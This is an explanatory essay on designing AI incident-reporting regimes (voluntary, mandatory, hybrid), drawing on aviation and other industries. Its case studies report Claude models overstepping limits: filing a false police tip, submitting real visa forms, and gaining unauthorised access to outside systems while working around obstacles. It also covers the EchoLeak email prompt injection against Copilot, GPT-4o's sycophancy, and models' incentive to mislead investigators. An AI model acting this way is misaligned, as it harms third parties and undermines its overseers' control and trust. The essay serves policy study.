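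This is a realistic plan for getting started, but it would postpone covering most of what the database records, including cases like the medical scribe's. Extending it later might also be difficult. Wei and Heim distinguish security work, which protects AI systems from outsiders, from safety work, which protects people from AI systems. Engineers can often patch a security flaw, but a model's harmful output may be probabilistic, with no single fault to repair. McGregor acknowledges that the two communities need different methods, and that forcing one community's methods on the other slows adoption.

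Fear of lawsuits can be an argument for or against mandatory reporting. Companies that fear lawsuits would be slow to report voluntarily, which is a reason to require them to. But a requirement can also leave less to report. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used in court. As remedies, GovAI recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and trials of "safe harbours", which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

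A safe harbour could protect only the report, like the existing protection for reports to CISA, without giving the company immunity for the incident itself. The same facts in emails, logs or witness testimony would not be protected. Such a safe harbour might increase reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that EU aviation law already combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. But protection that is enough for a pilot who fears losing a job may not be enough for an AI developer that fears a large damages award.

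### The case for legal duties

Outsiders seldom have the information they need to explain an AI failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold general descriptions, which are enough to categorize incidents and follow trends. An investigator may need the agent's activity logs, instructions and permissions to find the cause. The developer, or the business using the agent, usually holds these records. A law can require them to hand over this evidence, or at least an analysis based on it.

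The other reason to make reporting mandatory is selection bias. The companies with the most damaging incidents have the least reason to report them voluntarily, so a voluntary collection could look reassuring because the worst cases are missing.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out what a mandatory report should contain. A report on the Australian medical scribe would first state that harm occurred and identify its type, in this case mainly psychological. It would then give the contributing causes, separating technical faults from human ones, such as a doctor's failure to check the notes. A section on severity would cover how many people were exposed, how long the harm lasted and whether it could be repaired. The company would also describe the safeguards it had in place and its response, and supply technical documents about the software. The database's editors can describe the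 harm and name the system, but they usually have no access to the rest.

Those technical documents describe how a system works in general and may not explain a particular failure. CSET therefore recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that are not apparent when the company files its report.

Dixon and Frase would require reporting of near misses as well as incidents. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. The fault is the same as in a crash, and only luck made the outcome different. Reporting would remain voluntary for hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event.

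Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a narrower but much stronger duty. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. One of its claims might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled user without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, so evidence that the model had given such help would be reportable even if nobody had carried out an attack. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and order all relevant developers, not just the one that reported, to improve their security.

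This definition avoids the problem of California's high threshold, but developers would write the claims that determine what they must report. They would have a reason to keep those claims few and vague, unless the agency could reject a weak case. Ortega's proposal also concentrates on models already released to the public. He says that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, but without them the proposal would have missed this year's escapes during testing. For this reason, GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover training, evaluation and internal use.

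A wider duty to report instead risks giving officials more reports than they can read. Sidhu and colleagues note that it would burden both companies and authorities, especially if people had to review each report by hand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises governments to weigh the reliability of reports against the cost of processing them. But a high threshold can exclude harms that look trivial individually but are serious in total, such as thousands of unfair decisions by a hiring algorithm.

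Wei and Heim suggest reducing the burden of reporting severe incidents by having companies send a short notice soon after discovery and add the details and causes later. Officials could then decide quickly which cases needed attention. Wei and Heim also stress that the reporting threshold must be clear, since companies can use vague wording to avoid reporting. For less serious events, a brief standard form or a periodic summary might be enough.

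A reporting duty also does little if a company never discovers the incident. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach this summer, AI developers soon identified similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Most legal deadlines start when the company learns of the event, so a company that monitors its systems poorly may have little to report and still comply. Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard requirements for both monitoring and reporting a significant gap.

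### The case for combining them

In a 2024 paper, Dixon and Frase propose a "hybrid" framework that combines all three kinds of reporting. The law would require companies to report certain incidents, a voluntary channel would accept incidents outside the law's scope, and the public would have its own easily accessible channel. One government body would set minimum requirements for the data, which other agencies and private organisations could adapt to their fields. Reports about medical software and self-driving cars would then have enough information in common for researchers to compare them.

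In the scribe case, the patient could report the false note herself, and the software company could volunteer its analysis of the fault. If a similar note later led to a patient's death, the company might have to report it. Officials could then check the earlier reports for signs of the same fault.

The public channel would also catch incidents that companies miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Some harms, such as a patient's distress at reading her medical record, may leave no trace in a company's systems.

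One objection to a common framework is that it would impose a single view of harm, which McGregor deliberately avoided when he designed the database. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting legal definitions cause problems because they determine who must report, but that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. A government could therefore standardise the definition of a reportable incident and the basic facts, and still let researchers classify incidents in their own ways.

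A harder problem is the conflict between using reports to learn and using them to punish. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes, which in the US could mean mandatory reports to a regulator and voluntary ones to NIST. Companies would probably stop volunteering information if the regulator could use it against them. But if a confidential voluntary report also satisfied the legal duty to report, companies could hide serious incidents from the regulator by reporting them voluntarily.

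More reporting channels could also mean more paperwork. In US cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. A single point of entry that passed each report to the right agency would help.

Abraham and colleagues propose another combination, in which governments support public databases and use them to cross-check company reports. If a newspaper described a death involving a chatbot and the developer had filed nothing, the regulator could ask why. This would check individual cases rather than totals, because the database's monthly counts for self-driving cars barely matched California's.

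Cross-checking is difficult if the government keeps its files secret. An outsider may be unable to tell from California's anonymised summaries, for example, whether a company reported a particular event. The regulator could make the comparison itself, but the public would then have to trust it to do so. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce a failure and for the courts. To protect privacy, the public version would use broad categories instead of narrative text. This would remove valuable information, since Abraham and colleagues learned more about self-driving cars from the stories in the AI Incident Database than from the counts. A regulator could reduce the loss by publishing a short account of each incident after the investigation, with personal details and exploitable security flaws removed.

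### The factual disagreements

Much of the dispute is about how companies would behave. Supporters of a voluntary hub expect that confidentiality and a friendly agency would lead companies to report a useful share of incidents, including some serious ones. Dixon and Frase expect under-reporting. One way to test this would be to take serious incidents that came to light in other ways and check how many the companies had already reported. This would be a better test than counting voluntary reports, because a hub could receive thousands of minor reports and still miss the worst cases.

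The effect of a legal duty on companies' records is also uncertain. Companies might monitor their systems more closely, which would produce new knowledge, or they might write less down, in which case some knowledge could be lost. Rules on preserving data and a safe harbour should make closer monitoring more likely, but nobody yet knows how much protection AI developers would want before they reported candidly.

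People also disagree about how much minor events reveal about major ones. Abraham and colleagues suggest that every serious incident may be preceded by less severe ones. If so, a law that requires reports only after deaths or huge losses would miss the best warnings, and the case for including near misses is strong. But if the worst AI failures happen without smaller precursors, a broad duty to report would mostly add paperwork, and Ortega's narrow regime would be a better use of officials' time.

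The remaining disagreement is about which AI systems will cause the harm. Reporting duties on a few large developers make most sense if those companies' models cause the most serious incidents and the companies can detect them. Matias and Zhang are more worried about open models and widely distributed agents. The more harm these systems cause, the more governments will depend on reports from users, victims and journalists, whatever they require of developers.

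## What each channel catches and misses

Two incidents help compare the channels. In one, an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and nobody noticed for months. In the other, fraudsters stole $25.6 million using deepfakes (synthetic video and voices that imitate real people), and newspapers around the world reported it.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's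 records, where it had been marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

Hoefer writes that Anthropic had detected the tip in late September and that the police criticised what they called a delay of about two months. The visa applications Anthropic disclosed at the same time were 20 incomplete forms. A model filed one in May and 19 in August, after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. The State Department processed none of them.

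Public collection could not have found the false tip on its own, because to anyone outside Anthropic it looked like ordinary spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made it public on 9 October. The company withheld the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request, but news stories identified the police department. The AI Incident Database's editors could then file the case, probably as a near harm, since the spam label, not the model's own safeguards, kept the tip from detectives. An entry could include the model, the task and the outcome, but not the full instructions or the log.

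The federal guidance on control incidents fits this case best, although the agencies published it a week after the disclosure. A company could still argue that the action was not "uninstructed", because Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on web pages. But the model probably broke an implicit rule against sending false information to the police, and the guidance counts implicit rules. The visa applications are a clearer case because the model had been told to use a practice form.

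### A deepfake fraud

In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The worker then transferred company money to the fraudsters. Wei and Heim put the loss at $25.6 million.

The press reported the fraud that February and named Arup in May. This is an easy case for public collection because the loss was large, the use of AI was obvious and there were plenty of articles. The articles explain how the trick worked but not which software the fraudsters used, so an entry cannot name the developer.

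The table applies each rule as if it had been in force when and where the incident happened. The legal entries are inferences from the definitions, not rulings by any authority.

| Channel | False police tip | Deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection | Only after Anthropic's disclosure, with limited detail | Yes, from the first news stories, but without the software's name |
| CIRCIA | Probably not, since nobody compromised the police's computers | Probably not, since an employee sent the money and nobody needed to break in |
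| California SB 53 | No, since it caused no death, injury or catastrophic loss | No, since the loss was about a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not, since no serious harm followed | Only if the software used one of the most powerful models and its developer found out |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not, since no serious harm followed | Probably not, since general video software is not normally classed as high-risk |
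| H.R. 9477 | Perhaps by early October, if the bill covers harmless events during testing | Unlikely, unless a company covered by the bill knew its system was involved |
| October 2026 guidance | Probably, with logs and a root-cause analysis but no binding deadline | No, since the software did what the fraudsters wanted |

None of the laws in force clearly covers either incident. A lower threshold could have required Anthropic to report the false tip. It would have done little to get the fraud reported, because only the criminals knew which software they had used.

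The false tip reached the public because Anthropic chose to disclose it, which is some evidence for voluntary reporting. But Anthropic judged that the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact", so the case is weak evidence of whether companies would disclose serious ones. The company was also under scrutiny after a summer of escapes by AI agents. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent escapes from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. GovAI sees this as a sign of gaps in the existing reporting laws.

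A shorter legal deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police much, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the tip. If the law had required a report within seven days of discovery, Anthropic's would have been due around the beginning of October, at most a week or so before the company actually told the police.

Detection was also a problem in a more serious set of incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of model activity that found three such incidents. The search missed some tests that had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched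 about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Nobody outside the company could have run that search, and a reporting deadline alone would not have prompted it. Using Claude to review Claude's behaviour also has a weakness. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators.

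### What companies tell investors

US companies listed on a stock exchange must already tell investors about important events, whether or not AI is involved. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how many AI incidents appear in the resulting documents. They selected the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 or later from a 27 July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, and could match 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the matches.

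For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual and quarterly reports and its announcements of major events over the following 12 months. They sorted the results into four groups:

| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
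| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the other 194, it matched only one. For example, a company might warn investors about chatbots without mentioning the kind of harm its own chatbot had caused.

The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had large financial or legal consequences. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in connection with restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies made no specific disclosure about any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or about any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

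The main result is fairly robust. When the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure, they found no specific disclosures that their searches had missed. The boundary between the first two groups is less reliable, since a second reviewer disagreed with all three classifications in the legal-consequence group. The researchers later moved one of those cases to the first group, which raised the number of specific disclosures to five and left the combined total at seven.

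The study does not show that companies broke the law. Securities law generally requires disclosure of information that a reasonable investor would consider important, but an incident can badly hurt one person without affecting a large company's finances. Companies may also have discussed incidents in press releases or calls with investors, which the researchers did not search. All 307 incidents were already in the database, so the study cannot measure how many incidents companies kept entirely private.

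The study also doesn't show how companies would respond to a law written for AI incidents, but it does suggest that a general duty to investors is a poor substitute for one. The duty also leaves out many companies. The researchers excluded 243 incidents because the organisations involved were privately owned.

### Aviation and other industries

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries that have much longer experience of it: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases, and systems that combined learning with punishment were rare. Their review describes common practice, which is evidence that these designs are workable, but it does not measure which design prevents the most accidents.

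In aviation, mandatory and voluntary reporting serve different purposes. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident, which broadly means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must also report certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The board investigates the cause but does not regulate airlines, and plaintiffs may not use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

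NASA's voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, takes confidential reports of less serious events and near misses. If two aircraft come too close because a pilot misheard an instruction, the pilot can explain the mistake to NASA. Its analysts may call the pilot with questions before they remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, does not use these reports to punish people. It normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

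This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so people cannot use the voluntary system to avoid the consequences of the most serious events.

The FAA supplements this system with at least eight voluntary programmes for particular groups of workers, including flight attendants, technicians and dispatchers, who notice different things. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA, though nobody is legally required to report most of them. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

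That is an impressive result for voluntary reporting, but a bird strike is rarely embarrassing. Few people would blame an airline for one the way they might blame an AI company whose chatbot had encouraged a suicide.

Aviation incidents are also generally easier to notice and investigate than AI incidents. A pilot usually knows about a near miss from being there, but when Claude sent the false tip, there may have been no one watching who could have reported it. A plane crash is hard to overlook, and airliners must by law carry flight recorders that preserve evidence of the cause. The harm from an AI system can be spread over many people who do not know that AI was involved, and the relevant logs may no longer exist.

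Airlines are also a limited group of licensed companies, whereas anyone can download an AI model. Pesticides may be a closer comparison in this respect, because many people handle them and they can harm both users and people who eat treated food. The US therefore relies on reports from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments. A similar system for AI would be more complicated than aviation's, but more likely to receive reports from the people who were harmed.

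### What news stories leave out about AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes three groups of causes that news stories seldom reveal. System factors include the agent's training and its developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and any misleading information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding a request. The word "cognitive" doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a human.

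Three problems could have contributed to the false tip. Training might have rewarded the model for finishing tasks when it should have stopped. The instructions might not have ruled out live forms. Or the model might have treated the police form like a harmless example. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the full instructions, the web page as the model received it, the model's written reasoning and a record of each action.

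Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours it disclosed to "persistence", its term for Claude working around an obstacle when it cannot complete a task as given. The company is changing its training in response. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has also cut off live web access for internal evaluations. The training change addresses a system factor, and the web restriction addresses a contextual one. Outsiders cannot judge from news stories whether either measure would have prevented the false tip.

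The same problem affects EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant, 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot reveal private information by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices did not explain exactly why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have treated them as the user's, or it may have classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults might need different fixes.

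*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends putting basic facts in every incident report, including the exact version of the system and the tools it could use. Developers and the businesses using their agents would keep more sensitive material, such as complete logs, and give it to investigators on request. This would protect users' privacy better than publishing everything, but the approach depends on how long companies keep the logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if it detected a violation of its rules. If a customer's agent had sent the false tip, the log could have been deleted weeks before anyone looked for it.

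Specialist public databases can reduce the problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, labelled by how each failure happened where the evidence allowed. Its sources include security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations as well as real-world incidents. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. This share depends on which records the researchers collected, so it is not an estimate of how often agents cause harm.

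Even with access to company records, investigators may not find the cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had the training data and the logs, but could say only that several changes in combination "may have played a part". Sidhu and colleagues say the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage, and note that collecting information does not by itself reduce risk. These difficulties support CSET's recommendation that an independent agency investigate incidents.

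### Open models and the organisations that use AI

Laws aimed at frontier developers assume that those companies can see what their models do, but they often can't when the models are free to download. Matias and Zhang also object that New York's law identifies frontier models by the computing power and money used to train them. A smaller model connected to a company's bank account could do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions.

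Matias and Zhang would therefore base the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They would also extend reporting along the chain from the developer to the organisation using the system. This would add some paperwork. A small business might not understand its AI system well enough to explain a failure, but it would often be the first to receive a complaint.

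The licence-plate reader case in California, AI Incident Database entry 1697, shows why it matters whether reporting duties cover the users of AI systems as well as the developers. A police officer misused a surveillance system, and the database entry cites a news story about his guilty plea. A law covering only frontier developers would probably not apply, because the harm did not depend on a frontier model. A reporting duty on the police department, which was responsible for the officer's access, might have produced a report before the case reached court.

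Such a duty would work only if the department found the misuse and was willing to report it. Matias and Zhang note that New York's law gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. They also call for common standards for reporting and analysing incidents, since none exist yet.

In the Hong Kong fraud, the criminals were the ones using the software, so any report would have had to come from Arup, its banks or the police, who may not have known which software it was.
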